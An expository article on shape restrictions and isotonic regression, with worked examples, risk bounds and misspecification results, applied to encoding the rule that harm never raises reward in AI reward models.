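# Shape restrictions as a way to encode directional human knowledge and values in learned systems

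## What is a shape restriction, and how does it express a direction without a size?

A shape restriction is a requirement on the form of a function, such as never increasing in one input, that doesn't fix the function's exact values. Statisticians have worked with such requirements since the 1950s under the name order-restricted inference, which covers estimation and testing when the unknown quantities must follow a given order. The usual reason for imposing one is that people often know an effect's direction well before they know its size. A toxicologist can be sure that a higher dose does not make a poison safer without knowing the dose-response curve. Some value judgements also give a direction without a size. An example relevant to training AI systems is the rule that more harm should never raise reward, which is the score that a learned function, the reward model, gives to a system's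 output during training.

Let h be the amount of harm in an output and r(h) its reward. The rule that more harm must never raise the reward means that r(h′) − r(h) must be zero or negative whenever h′ is larger than h. This fixes the sign of the difference but not its size. The functions r = −0.01h and r = −1000h both obey the rule, although harm would barely affect training under the first and would outweigh every other consideration under the second. The rule also allows different curvatures. Each further unit of harm lowers the reward by more than the last under r = −h² and by less under r = −√h. The reward can also stay at zero up to some threshold and then drop by 100. Because the inequality is weak, even a constant reward, which doesn't depend on harm at all, satisfies the rule. Ensuring that more harm always lowers the reward requires the strict version, r(h′) < r(h), or a minimum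 slope, which already specifies a size.

The rule excludes any rise in the reward, however small and wherever it occurs. A reward that rises by 0.001 between two neighbouring levels of harm breaks the rule, even if it falls by 50 over the whole range.

Many social norms have this form. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, list several: a larger fine for a longer parking violation, more pay for a babysitter who works more hours, and a higher transplant priority for a sicker patient. A society can firmly hold any of these norms without having decided how large the fines or the hourly rate should be. Wang and Gupta call the approach deontological because it sets a rule for how a model may respond to each individual case, regardless of the average outcomes for groups.

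### Monotone functions, fixed inputs and partial orders

A monotone function moves in one direction only. A function f of a single input is non-decreasing if

u ≤ v implies f(u) ≤ f(v),

and non-increasing if the same condition implies f(u) ≥ f(v). The harm rule asks for a non-increasing reward.

Real outputs differ in more than their harm, however. One answer is longer, another more accurate, a third more useful to the person who asked. A ceteris paribus restriction ("other things equal") therefore applies only when every other input stays fixed. If x stands for all the other features of an output, the rule becomes

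r(x, h + δ) ≤ r(x, h) for every δ > 0, every x and every h.

Wang and Gupta write the condition with the opposite sign, for inputs that should only help. They note that for a differentiable function it is a condition on the slope. For harm, the slope ∂r/∂h must never be positive.

The restriction applies only when every other input stays fixed, so it does not rank a harmful but very useful answer against a harmless but useless one. It therefore leaves open how much usefulness would make up for a given amount of harm. It also does not control averages. Suppose that useful answers earn 1.0 when harmless and 0.8 when mildly harmful, and that useless answers earn 0.4 and 0.2. Harm then lowers the reward by 0.2 in both groups. But if nine in ten of the mildly harmful answers are useful, and only one in ten of the harmless ones, the mildly harmful answers average 0.74 and the harmless ones 0.46.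 This is Simpson's paradox, and Wang and Gupta show that it prevents a ceteris paribus restriction from guaranteeing the matching order of group averages. For scores that are never negative, they prove that the average that ought to be lower can exceed the other by at most a factor C, the largest ratio between the frequencies of any given x in the two groups. In the example, C is 9 and the actual ratio is about 1.6, so the limit can be loose.

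Harm itself may also have several dimensions. Let the first coordinate of u = (u₁, u₂) measure how severe a harm is and the second how many people suffer it. A natural ordering puts

u ≼ v if and only if u₁ ≤ v₁ and u₂ ≤ v₂.

This is a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs are ranked and others are not. A grave harm to many people ranks as worse than a slight harm to one. A grave harm to one person and a slight harm to many are not ranked against each other, so a reward that respects the order may give either of them the higher value. Two levels of severity and two of reach give four kinds of harm and six pairs, and the order ranks five of those pairs. *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression* (Guntuboyina and Sen, 2017) defines a partial order by three conditions, which are that u ≼ u, that u ≼ v and v ≼ w imply u ≼ w, and that u ≼ v and v ≼ u imply u = v. Here u ≼ v means that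 v is at least as bad as u, and a reward r respects the order if u ≼ v implies r(u) ≥ r(v). A partial order is useful for someone trying to write down human values because it can include the comparisons on which people agree and omit the rest.

### Fitting a function that respects the order

Suppose raters have scored outputs at five grades of harm, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), with the same number of ratings at each grade. The raw mean rewards are 0.90, 0.60, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.10. Assume the outputs at different grades are alike in every other respect, so that Simpson's paradox cannot arise. The means fall as harm rises, except between grades 1 and 2, where they increase by 0.10. That increase may be real or it may be noise in the ratings. A person who accepts the harm rule treats it as noise and looks for the values closest to the raw means that obey the rule.

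Isotonic regression finds that set. It is the least-squares fit among all sequences that respect the given order. Here it means choosing five values θ₀ to θ₄ that make

(0.90 − θ₀)² + (0.60 − θ₁)² + (0.70 − θ₂)² + (0.30 − θ₃)² + (0.10 − θ₄)²

as small as possible, subject to θ₀ ≥ θ₁ ≥ θ₂ ≥ θ₃ ≥ θ₄.

Isotonic regression can be described geometrically. The five raw means are the coordinates of a point in five-dimensional space, and the non-increasing sequences form a region of that space. The region is convex, because a mixture of two non-increasing sequences is also non-increasing, and it contains its boundary. Any point outside such a region has exactly one nearest point within it, called its projection. Isotonic regression projects the data onto the region and leaves data already inside it unchanged. The same geometry underlies the theory of how much accuracy a correct restriction can add,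 and *On Risk Bounds in Isotonic and Other Shape Restricted Regression Problems* (Chatterjee, Guntuboyina and Sen, 2015) derives bounds for this.

Nobody needs five-dimensional geometry to compute the answer. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm does it with simple averages:

1. Start at grade 0 and move up the grades, comparing each value with the one before it.
2. On reaching a value that is higher than its predecessor, replace both with their average, weighted by the number of ratings behind each. The two grades now form a block with a single value.
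3. Compare the block with the value before it. If the block is higher, merge the two and average again, going back as far as necessary.
4. Carry on upwards, treating each block as one value, until the last grade is in place.

In the example, the first comparison passes because 0.60 is below 0.90. The next fails because 0.70 is above 0.60, so the two means pool to 0.65. This pooled value is below 0.90, so there is no need to go back further, and 0.30 and 0.10 follow in the right order.

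| Harm grade | Raw mean reward | Non-increasing fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Chatterjee and colleagues state a standard test for projections of this kind, and it confirms that no other non-increasing sequence is closer to the raw means than the fit. The test uses the residuals, which are the raw means minus the fit: 0, −0.05, 0.05, 0, 0. When the residuals are multiplied term by term with the fitted values, the products must sum to zero. With any other non-increasing sequence, they must sum to zero or less. For the fit, the sum is −0.05 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.65 = 0. For another sequence ω, numbered from ω₀, it is 0.05 × (ω₂ − ω₁), which cannot be positive if ω never increases.

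The algorithm created a tie in reward between grades 1 and 2, not a drop. In general, where the data run against the stated direction, the closest permitted fit is flat, meaning no effect. The fit is a series of level blocks, each equal to the average of its observations, and the data determine where the blocks begin and end. A block can grow to include more grades. If the mean at grade 3 had been 0.80 instead of 0.30, it would have exceeded the pooled 0.65, and grades 1 to 3 would all have ended up at 0.70. Each grade's mean is weighted by its number of ratings. With 30 ratings at grade 1 and 10 at grade 2, the pooled value for those two grades would be 0.625, closer to the better-measured mean at grade 1.

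The fitted value at a single grade also has an explicit formula. For a non-increasing order it reads

θ̂ⱼ = max over v ≥ j of ( min over u ≤ j of the average of yᵤ, …, yᵥ ),

where y stands for the raw means and every grade has equal weight. In words: consider every run of neighbouring grades that includes grade j. For each possible end point v, find the start point u that gives the lowest average. Then take the highest of these lowest averages. For grade 1, runs that end at grade 1 have a lowest average of 0.60, runs that end at grade 2 have 0.65, runs that end at grade 3 have about 0.53, and runs that end at grade 4 have about 0.43. The highest is 0.65, the value that pooling produced. Statisticians know this as the min-max formula, because for a non-decreasing order the minimum and the maximum change places. Guntuboyina and Sen credit it with making a precise study of the fit possible,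 since most other shape-restricted fits have no closed expression of this sort.

None of this depends much on the choice of squared error as the measure of distance. Jordan, Mühlemann and Ziegel (2019), in *Optimal solutions to the isotonic regression problem*, recall a classical result that the same one-directional fit is best under every Bregman loss, a family that includes squared error and the other losses for which the mean is the best single guess. They contrast this with parametric models, such as a curve with a few adjustable coefficients, where changing the loss can move the fitted curve substantially. They also show that the property generally fails for unimodal functions, which change direction once. A person who supplies only a direction and wants to estimate means therefore doesn't have to choose among the Bregman losses.

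### Where the method came from

Several groups derived these results independently in the 1950s. In *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information*, Ayer, Brunk and colleagues (1955) gave the pooling procedure for a series of success probabilities known never to rise from one setting to the next, the same direction as in the harm example. Whenever an observed success rate exceeded the one before it, they merged the two sets of trials and computed a single rate. They proved that repeating this step yields the maximum likelihood estimates, the values under which the observed data are most probable. Their examples were bio-assay, which measures the strength of a substance by its effect on living things, and a problem about proximity fuzes. They noted that an investigator might well find the same grouping by intuition.

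In the same journal issue, *Maximum Likelihood Estimates of Monotone Parameters* (Brunk, 1955) treated parameters that follow a function of several variables, monotone in each one separately, as a reward might be in severity and reach. *Maximum likelihood estimation of partially or completely ordered parameters* (van Eeden, 1956) gave a method for partial orders that van Eeden considered much less laborious than Brunk's. The method first reduces the order to what she called its essential restrictions, those that do not already follow from the others. Five harm grades in a row have ten ordered pairs but only four essential restrictions, one for each pair of neighbours. The method then leaves out one of these restrictions and finds the best estimates under the rest. If the estimates satisfy the missing restriction, they are the answer. If they violate it, the two parameters concerned must be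 equal, so one can pool their samples and solve a smaller problem. Her set-up also lets the investigator confine each parameter to an interval, which can add rough knowledge of size where it exists.

Guntuboyina and Sen trace shape-restricted regression back to Hildreth's work in economics around the same time. Hildreth studied production functions, which relate a firm's inputs to its output, and assumed only that more input never lowers output and that each further unit adds no more than the one before. This restricts curvature as well as direction, again without specifying any magnitudes. Economic theory likewise treats utility as increasing and concave in the same sense, and finance theory requires the price of a call option to fall as the strike price rises. In 1972 Barlow, Bartholomew, Bremner and Brunk brought the field together in a book, *Statistical inference under order restrictions*.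 Researchers have since used isotonic regression in dose-response studies, psychology and genetics, and machine-learning engineers have built monotone restrictions into decision trees and neural networks.

### Reward models

The five-grade example assumed that raters give numerical rewards. In language model training, raters usually have the easier task of comparing two answers to the same prompt. A reward model turns these comparisons into a score. It is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by a small component that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Training uses the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts any difference into a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the loss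 for one comparison as −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. If the chosen answer already scores 0.8 higher than the rejected one, the model gives that choice a probability of 69% and the loss is 0.37. If the rater had picked the other answer, the loss would be 1.17 and training would push the two scores towards each other. Developers then train the language model itself to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Lambert describes it as one of several methods that developers now apply after a model's initial training.

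The loss depends only on differences in score, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairwise data can identify relative rewards but no absolute level. This suits a shape restriction well, because the harm rule is also about differences. In Bradley-Terry terms, the rule is that when two answers are alike except that one is more harmful, raters prefer the less harmful one at least half the time. If the raw means in the example were reward-model scores, the model would predict that raters choose the grade 1 answer over the grade 2 answer in only 47.5% of comparisons. The pooled fit moves that figure to exactly 50%. The rule gives only a direction, so how far the other probabilities lie above one half has to be estimated from the comparisons.

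A shape restriction is also harder to apply to a reward model than to a dose-response curve for another reason. An experimenter can raise the dose while holding the other inputs fixed, but a reward model's input is text. The model condenses a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 for one of the smaller LLaMA models that Liu and colleagues tabulate), and none of them is labelled "harm". Someone has to supply h before requiring that r never increase in h. In practice, h will be a score that a rater or another model assigns as a proxy for the actual harm.

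## How much does a correct restriction improve an estimate?

In the five-grade example, isotonic regression moved two raw means by 0.05 each. If the true mean rewards never rise with harm, that move brought the five values closer to the truth in total squared error. This result requires no assumption about the noise, because the method projects the data onto a convex set.

### Why projection cannot increase the total error

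Let y be the raw means, θ* the true means, K the set of sequences that obey the restriction, and θ̂ the point of K closest to y. Let ‖a‖² be the sum of the squared entries of a, and a·b the sum of the products of matching entries.

Take any u in K and move a small fraction t of the way from θ̂ towards u. Convexity keeps the new point inside K, so it cannot be closer to y than θ̂ is. Expanding the two squared distances turns this into

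2t (y − θ̂)·(u − θ̂) ≤ t² ‖u − θ̂‖².

Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves (y − θ̂)·(u − θ̂) ≤ 0. A correct restriction means that θ* is itself in K, so u can be θ*. Then

‖y − θ*‖² = ‖y − θ̂‖² + ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² − 2 (y − θ̂)·(θ* − θ̂),

and since the last product is zero or negative,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ ‖y − θ*‖² − ‖y − θ̂‖².

The total squared error therefore falls by at least the squared distance the data moved. In the example, this squared distance is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. Suppose the true mean is 0.60 at both grade 1 and grade 2, and the other three raw means are exactly right. The raw means of 0.60 and 0.70 then have a total squared error of 0.01, and the pooled value of 0.65 reduces it to 0.005. The inequality applies only to the total, so the error at a single grade can grow. Here the raw mean for grade 1 was exactly right, and its pooled value is off by 0.05.

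It also doesn't indicate the average gain. If the raw means are already in order, the projection doesn't change them, so the estimate doesn't improve. How often that happens depends on how far apart the true means are relative to the noise.

### The largest gain: a flat truth

Suppose that harm has no effect on the true reward, and that each of n raw means has independent normal noise with variance σ². Without a restriction, the total risk (the expected squared error summed over all the grades) is nσ². With the restriction, it depends on the statistical dimension of K.

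This is defined for cones, which are sets that still contain a point after it is multiplied by any positive number. Monotone sequences form a cone. Draw n independent standard normal numbers, project them onto K, and take the squared length of the result. Its average over many draws is the statistical dimension:

δ(K) = E‖Π_K(g)‖²,

where g is the random draw and Π_K the projection. *Living on the edge* (2013), a study of convex optimisation with random data, shows that δ extends the ordinary notion of dimension. A plane has a statistical dimension of 2, and the whole n-dimensional space has n. A cone can have any value in between, whole or fractional.

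With a flat truth, the raw means are a constant plus σg. Adding a constant to all the raw means shifts the fit by the same constant, and multiplying the noise by σ multiplies the error of the fit by σ. The total risk is therefore exactly σ²δ(K). For monotone sequences of length n, the statistical dimension is

δ(K) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which grows only as fast as the logarithm of n.

| Number of grades | Total risk of the raw means, in units of σ² | Total risk of the monotone fit | Share of the risk that remains |
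|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 46% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 0.7% |

*On the Degrees of Freedom in Shape-Restricted Regression* (Meyer and Woodroofe, 2000) measures the effective dimension of such a model by how strongly the fitted values respond to changes in the data. For isotonic regression, as Chatterjee and colleagues recount, this equals the number of distinct values in the fit, so δ(K), the sum of the series, is the average number of distinct values when the truth is flat. With two grades, the raw means come out in the right order half the time, which gives two values, and in the wrong order half the time, which gives one, so the average is 1.5, or 1 + 1/2.

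If the truth is flat, someone who knows this can average all the data and have a total risk of σ², compared with 5.19σ² at a hundred grades for someone who knows only the direction. Knowing the sign of the values as well can reduce the risk. *Living on the edge* includes the case in which the values must be both ordered and non-negative, where the statistical dimension is exactly half what it is for order alone. If the true values are all zero, the total risk for five grades is then 1.14σ².

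### Why the gain fades when the true means are far apart

Two grades are enough to show how the restriction affects the estimates when harm does matter. Suppose their true means differ by some multiple of σ in the stated direction. The restriction changes the estimates only when noise reverses the order of the raw means, and we can calculate the resulting risk exactly.

| True gap, in units of σ | Chance that the raw means are in the wrong order | Total risk of the monotone fit (raw means: 2.00) |
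|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 1 | 24% | 1.66 |
| 2 | 8% | 1.87 |
| 3 | 2% | 1.97 |

When the gap is three noise standard deviations, the restriction barely improves the estimate. It adds information only where the data leave the direction in doubt, so collecting more ratings makes it less valuable. Four times as many ratings per grade halve the noise standard deviation σ, so a gap that was 1σ is now 2σ, and the saving falls from 17% of the risk to 6%.

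For longer sequences, Bellec (2015), in *Sharp oracle inequalities for Least Squares estimators in shape restricted regression*, bounds the total risk when the true sequence consists of flat stretches. The risk is at most σ² times the sum of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n over the stretches, where n is the number of grades in each stretch. Suppose there are five grades, and the true reward is 0.8 for the three mildest and 0.2 for the other two. The bound is then (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) + (1 + 1/2) = 3.33 times σ², compared with a risk of 5σ² for the raw means. If all five true means differ, every stretch has length one and the bound is also 5σ², so it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

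That is an upper bound, and with noisy data the actual risk can be well below it. Guntuboyina and Sen report Oymak and Hassibi's result that the total risk divided by σ² approaches this sum as σ goes to zero, so the bound becomes exact as the noise vanishes. A correct direction is thus most useful for telling apart neighbouring grades with similar rewards. It adds little when comparing harmless answers with gravely harmful ones, because the ratings already distinguish them clearly.

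### Does every grade benefit?

The estimate for grade 1 got worse in one data set. Whether the estimate for a single grade can get worse on average depends on the order.

When all the grades fall in a single order, a correct restriction improves the estimate for every grade. Lee (1981), in *The Quadratic Loss of Isotonic Regression Under Normality*, proved that with independent normal data each fitted value has a smaller expected squared error than the corresponding raw mean. Kelly (1989), in *Stochastic Reduction of Loss in Estimating Normal Means by Isotonic Regression*, proved the stronger result that the absolute error of each fitted value is stochastically smaller, meaning that it is never more likely than the raw mean's error to exceed any given size. The improvement therefore holds for any loss that grows with the absolute error.

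A correct restriction can make an estimate worse when it only partially orders the means. *Quadratic Loss of Order Restricted Estimators for Treatment Means with a Control* (Lee, 1988) considers the restriction that a control's mean is no higher than that of any of k treatments, with no ranking among the treatments. When k is large and each mean is weighted by its sample size, the restricted estimate of the control's mean has a larger expected squared error than the plain sample mean.

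This happens because the fit compares the control with the treatments whose sample means happen to be lowest. Suppose all the true means are zero, the noise variance is 1, there are 100 treatments, and the control's sample mean is exactly right. The lowest treatment mean will typically be around −2.5, and the next around −2.1. Since the restriction doesn't allow any treatment to lie below the control, the fit pools the control with about five of them, at roughly −1.7. The total squared error of these six values falls from about 21 to about 17, as the projection inequality requires, but the control's absolute error rises from zero to 1.7.

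The harm rule could easily take this form. Someone might state only that a harmless answer deserves at least as high a reward as each of a hundred kinds of harmful answer, without ranking the kinds. The restricted fit would then tend to overstate the reward of harmless answers, the one category that appears in every comparison. Lee also gives conditions under which the estimates of the control and all the treatments improve, so the damage is avoidable. Chang and Shinozaki, in a Japanese-language discussion of these problems, note that the outcome depends on the number of means, the number of constraints and which combination of means one wants to estimate.

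### How fast the error falls with one input

Harm scores are often finer than five grades. Suppose instead that n answers each have their own harm score and a single rating with noise variance σ². The unrestricted estimate of each true reward is the rating itself, and rating more answers does not reduce its error. A monotone fit can be much more accurate because it averages the ratings of answers with similar harm scores. From here on, risk means the average per point.

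We can roughly estimate the improvement by averaging neighbouring ratings. Suppose there are n ratings, each with noise variance σ², and the true reward falls fairly evenly by a total of V from the least to the most harmful answer. Averaging a block of m neighbouring ratings reduces the noise variance to σ²/m, but the true reward changes by about mV/n within the block, which adds a squared error of about (mV/n)². Longer blocks reduce the first error and increase the second. The two are equal when m = (σn/V)^(2/3), which gives an expected squared error on the order of (σ²V/n)^(2/3). With 1,000 ratings, σ = 1 and V = 1, a block holds about 100 ratings and the expected squared error is on the order of 0.01, compared with 1 for the raw ratings.

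Zhang (2002), in *Risk Bounds in Isotonic Regression*, proved that the least-squares fit achieves this rate. For normal noise the bound is

risk ≤ 12.3 × [ (σ²V/n)^(2/3) + σ²(1 + log n)/n ].

The constant is conservative, and for the example above the bound is 0.22. Zhang also showed that with many data points the worst-case risk lies between about 0.4 and 7.6 times (σ²V/n)^(2/3), so a better proof cannot improve the exponent. Halving the risk takes about 2.8 (2^(3/2)) times as much data. If V is so large that the true values are widely spread, this rate no longer applies and the risk returns to the noise level σ², as it did for the well-separated grades.

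The logarithmic term comes from spikes in the fit near large jumps and at the two ends of the range. When the true function is flat, the squared error at a point j places from an end is on the order of σ²/j, so more data hardly reduces it at the very end. For a reward that depends on harm, one of those ends is the most severe harm in the data, and the estimate there can be poor even when the average risk is low.

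Some true functions are easier than the worst case. A reward might stay level up to a threshold of harm and then drop to a lower level. Chatterjee and colleagues proved a bound that takes advantage of this. Cut the range of harm into k segments in any way, and let D be the largest change in the true reward within a segment. Then

risk ≤ 4 × [ D² + (4kσ²/n) log(en/k) ],

and the bound holds for whichever cut makes the right-hand side smallest. For a function with a few flat steps, a cut at the steps gives D = 0, and the risk is of the order of log n / n. For a steadily falling function, the best cut leads back to roughly n^(−2/3). Everything in between gets an intermediate rate. They also proved, for steadily changing functions and for well-separated steps, that no other estimator could do better by more than logarithmic factors, even if it were told the approximate shape of the truth.

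For normal noise, Bellec reduced the bound for k flat steps to (kσ²/n) log(en/k) and showed that the constant cannot be made smaller for the least-squares fit. An analyst who knew where the steps were would have a risk of kσ²/n, so the logarithmic factor comes from having to find them. With one threshold (k = 2), 1,000 ratings and σ = 1, Bellec's bound is 0.014. Halving it takes about 2.2 times as many ratings.

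Knowledge about curvature can make the error shrink even faster as data grows. If each additional unit of harm is known to matter at least as much as the last, and the harm scores are equally spaced, the worst-case rate improves to about n^(−4/5), and halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data. Bellec found that this advantage depends on the spacing, because for some unequally spaced scores no estimator can guarantee a rate better than n^(−2/3).

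These rates slightly overstate the benefit of the restriction, because they compare it with raw ratings that nobody would use on their own. The rough calculation above never used the direction of the effect. A moving average with a well-chosen window would reach the same order of error for any function that changes evenly, rising or falling. The direction helps by setting the window. The blocks of the monotone fit are wide where the function is flat and narrow where it is steep, and, as Guntuboyina and Sen point out, the analyst has no setting to tune.

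### What happens with more inputs

The good rates do not survive the addition of many inputs. Han, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Isotonic regression in general dimensions*, studied functions that are monotone in each of d inputs, with data on a regular grid, noise of variance 1 and true values between −1 and 1. Up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case risk is of the order of

n^(−min{2/(d+2), 1/d}).

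| Number of inputs | Order of the risk | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times as much |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| 3 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 10 | n^(−1/10) | 1,024 times |

Han and colleagues proved a matching lower bound that holds for every possible estimator, so the least-squares fit is not the cause of this. They obtained similar results for data at random positions.

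The restriction helps less as the number of inputs grows because fewer pairs of points are ranked. Grid points whose coordinates have the same total form a layer in which no point ranks above another, since a point that is higher in one input must be lower in some other. A function could be 0 everywhere below this layer, 1 everywhere above it, and take any values between 0 and 1 on the layer itself without breaking the restriction. The restriction then doesn't help estimate the values on the layer. In a grid of a million points, the largest such layer has 1,000 points with two inputs, 7,500 with three and 55,252 with six. In general, for n grid points and d inputs, the largest layer's share of the grid is of order n^(−1/d), which explains the rate for two or more inputs.

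Even when the true function is constant, the risk of the least-squares fit with d ≥ 3 inputs is of order n^(−2/d), up to logarithmic factors. With ten inputs, halving this risk takes 32 times as much data, whereas a simple average of all the ratings would need only twice as much. Deng and Zhang (2018), in *Isotonic Regression in Multi-Dimensional Spaces and Graphs*, suspected that the least-squares fit does poorly because it averages over regions that can have very irregular boundaries. They replaced these regions with rectangular blocks and proved that the new estimator keeps the worst-case rate n^(−1/d), and that its risk for a function with K flat rectangular pieces is of order K/n times the d-th power of a logarithm. If the function depends on only a few of the inputs, the estimator also comes close to the accuracy possible for someone who knew which ones.

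For a constant function with ten inputs and a million data points, however, that power of a logarithm exceeds 10¹¹, so the bound is far above the noise level and guarantees nothing. The improvement is real for three or four inputs and very large samples.

The risk returns to the fast rate, of order n^(−2/3), under the stronger assumption that the function is a sum of monotone functions, one for each input. The constant depends on d. Guntuboyina and Sen show that on a complete grid the least-squares estimate of each component is exactly what it would be if all the other components were known. But additivity assumes much more than a direction. For a reward, it would mean that a given increase in harm lowers the reward by the same amount whether the answer is useful or useless, and that severity matters equally whether one person suffers or a thousand do. Han and colleagues mention several genetic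 studies in which researchers found additive models inadequate, even though the individual effects plausibly had a known direction.

For reward models, the situation is in one respect worse than the table suggests. The results of Han and colleagues assume a known direction for every input, but the harm rule gives one only for harm. The rule compares only answers that match in everything but harm, and a data set of free-form text may contain no such pair. The restriction then ranks no pair of observations, so projecting the ratings onto it leaves them unchanged. In that case, any gain has to come from combining the direction with a model that generalizes from one answer to another.

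### Sign constraints in linear regression

The simplest such model is linear. It predicts a rating as β₁x₁ + … + β_p x_p, where the x's are features of an answer and the β's are coefficients to be estimated. If we know whether a feature should raise or lower the rating, we know the sign of its coefficient. If we measure harmlessness instead of harm, so that more of every feature should raise the rating, the restriction is that no coefficient may be negative. Non-negative least squares finds the best-fitting coefficients that satisfy this restriction.

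How much a non-negativity constraint improves an estimate depends on how the features are related. If they are uncorrelated, the constraint acts on each coefficient separately and replaces negative estimates with zero. This halves the risk for a coefficient whose true value is zero and changes almost nothing for one that is clearly positive. The halving is consistent with a result in *Living on the edge*, that the set of non-negative vectors in p dimensions has a statistical dimension of p/2. The paper also proves a theorem about recovering unknown coefficients from noiseless random measurements. It implies that if s of the coefficients are positive and the rest are zero, the constraint reduces the number of measurements needed from p to about s + (p − s)/2, a reduction of at most half. For example, with 100 independent normal features, ten of which have positive coefficients, about 55 measurements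 are enough instead of 100.

Positively correlated features change the picture. In ordinary regression, two nearly identical features can receive coefficients of +1,000 and −1,000, which almost cancel in the predictions and leave room to fit noise. Analysts usually prevent this by regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients. The lasso, for instance, penalises the sum of their absolute values. A sign constraint makes the cancellation impossible. Suppose that the ratings and features have mean zero, that each feature has variance 1, and that every pair of features has a correlation of at least ρ > 0. For non-negative coefficients, every cross term in the variance of the predictions is then positive, so

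variance of the predictions ≥ ρ (β₁ + … + β_p)².

The predictions are a projection of the ratings onto a cone, so their variance cannot exceed that of the ratings. The sum of the coefficients is therefore at most the standard deviation of the ratings divided by √ρ. If the standard deviation is 2 and ρ is 0.5, the sum cannot exceed 2.83, however many features there are. The constraint limits the same quantity as the lasso, but without a penalty strength to choose.

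A limit of this kind keeps the prediction error small even when features outnumber ratings. If the truth is linear with non-negative coefficients and the noise is normal, the part of the error that depends on the number of features grows only as √(log p / n), where p is the number of features and n is the number of ratings. Going from a thousand features to a million multiplies that part by about 1.4. In 2013, Meinshausen and, separately, Slawski and Hein used this mechanism to prove guarantees for high-dimensional regression.

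The argument depends on the correlation condition. If one feature is the negative of another, equal positive coefficients on the two cancel, however large they are. Usefulness and harmlessness may well be negatively correlated among answers to dangerous questions, since the more useful answers tend to be more harmful. The argument would then fail for the two features whose trade-off the reward has to learn.

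## What happens when the restriction is wrong?

Isotonic regression cannot increase the total squared error if the true means obey the restriction. If they don't, this guarantee no longer holds. The method still returns an ordered sequence, and more ratings can only bring it as close to the true means as an ordered sequence can get.

### The fit approaches the closest permitted sequence

Let θ̃ be the projection of the true means θ* onto K, which makes it the permitted sequence closest to the truth. Projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart, so

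‖θ̂ − θ̃‖ ≤ ‖y − θ*‖.

As the number of ratings per grade grows, the raw means y approach θ*, so the fit θ̂ approaches θ̃. This limit equals θ* if the restriction is correct, but if it is false, the fit has a bias of θ̃ − θ* that more data cannot remove.

This bias also sets a minimum error for every data set. The inequality (y − θ̂)·(u − θ̂) ≤ 0 holds for any point and its projection, so we can put θ* in place of y, θ̃ in place of θ̂, and θ̂ in place of u. Expanding the squared distance then gives

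‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≥ ‖θ̂ − θ̃‖² + ‖θ̃ − θ*‖².

Fang and Guntuboyina's *On the risk of convex-constrained least squares estimators under misspecification* (2017) distinguishes two quantities, the distance between the fit and θ̃ and the amount by which the squared error exceeds the squared bias. Both can be tiny even when the fit is far from the truth.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved how quickly the fit approaches θ̃ when there are n points with one rating each. Their bound for a correct restriction carries over almost unchanged, with θ̃ in place of the truth. For any cut of the range into k segments,

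average expected squared distance from θ̂ to θ̃ ≤ 4 × [ S² + (4kσ²/n) log(en/k) ],

where S² is the average, over all points, of the squared difference between θ̃ at that point and θ̃ at the end of its segment. The distance shrinks at a rate of at least n^(−2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, however badly the truth violates the order. If θ̃ consists of a few flat steps, the rate is close to 1/n. They also showed that θ̃ never has more flat steps than the truth has flat stretches, so projecting a simple truth gives a simple result.

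Guntuboyina and Sen also bound the distance to the truth itself. For any true sequence, the risk is at most the average squared bias plus (4kσ²/n) log(en/k), where k is now the number of flat steps in θ̃. If k grows much more slowly than n, the second term vanishes and the risk approaches the average squared bias, which is the lowest error any permitted sequence can achieve.

Restrictions on curvature behave in the same way. *Global risk bounds and adaptation in univariate convex regression* (2013) shows that when the true function isn't convex, a fit forced to be convex estimates the closest convex function. If the true function is concave, as in an example from the paper, the closest convex function is a straight line. So if someone requires each further unit of harm to matter at least as much as the last, when in fact each matters less, the fit will make every unit matter equally.

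### When the truth runs wholly against the restriction

Suppose the true mean rewards at the five grades are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the restriction requires a non-increasing sequence. The pooling algorithm merges all five grades into one block at 0.4, because each grade's mean exceeds that of the block before it. The squared biases are 0.04, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.04, which average 0.02. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the projection is always constant when the true sequence runs in the opposite direction throughout.

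A false restriction can still help when ratings are scarce. Suppose single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 and each grade has m of them. Each raw mean has a risk of 0.25/m. If we treat the fit as the overall mean of all 5m ratings, its risk is 0.02 + 0.05/m, the squared bias plus the variance. The two risks are equal at ten ratings per grade, and with fewer ratings the fit has the lower risk.

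| Ratings per grade | Risk of the raw means | Risk of the fit, treated as the overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0205 |
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0.02005 |

Treating the fit as the overall mean slightly understates its error. With few ratings, noise will put some neighbouring means in the permitted order, and the fit will then have more than one block. Bellec's bound for flat stretches extends to a false restriction. Here it limits the total risk to the total squared bias plus 2.28 times the variance of a raw mean, so the true break-even point is between about seven and ten ratings per grade. The break-even point also depends on how false the restriction is. If the true means rose half as steeply, from 0.3 to 0.5, the average squared bias would be 0.005, and treating the fit as the overall mean would give a break-even point of 40 ratings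 per grade.

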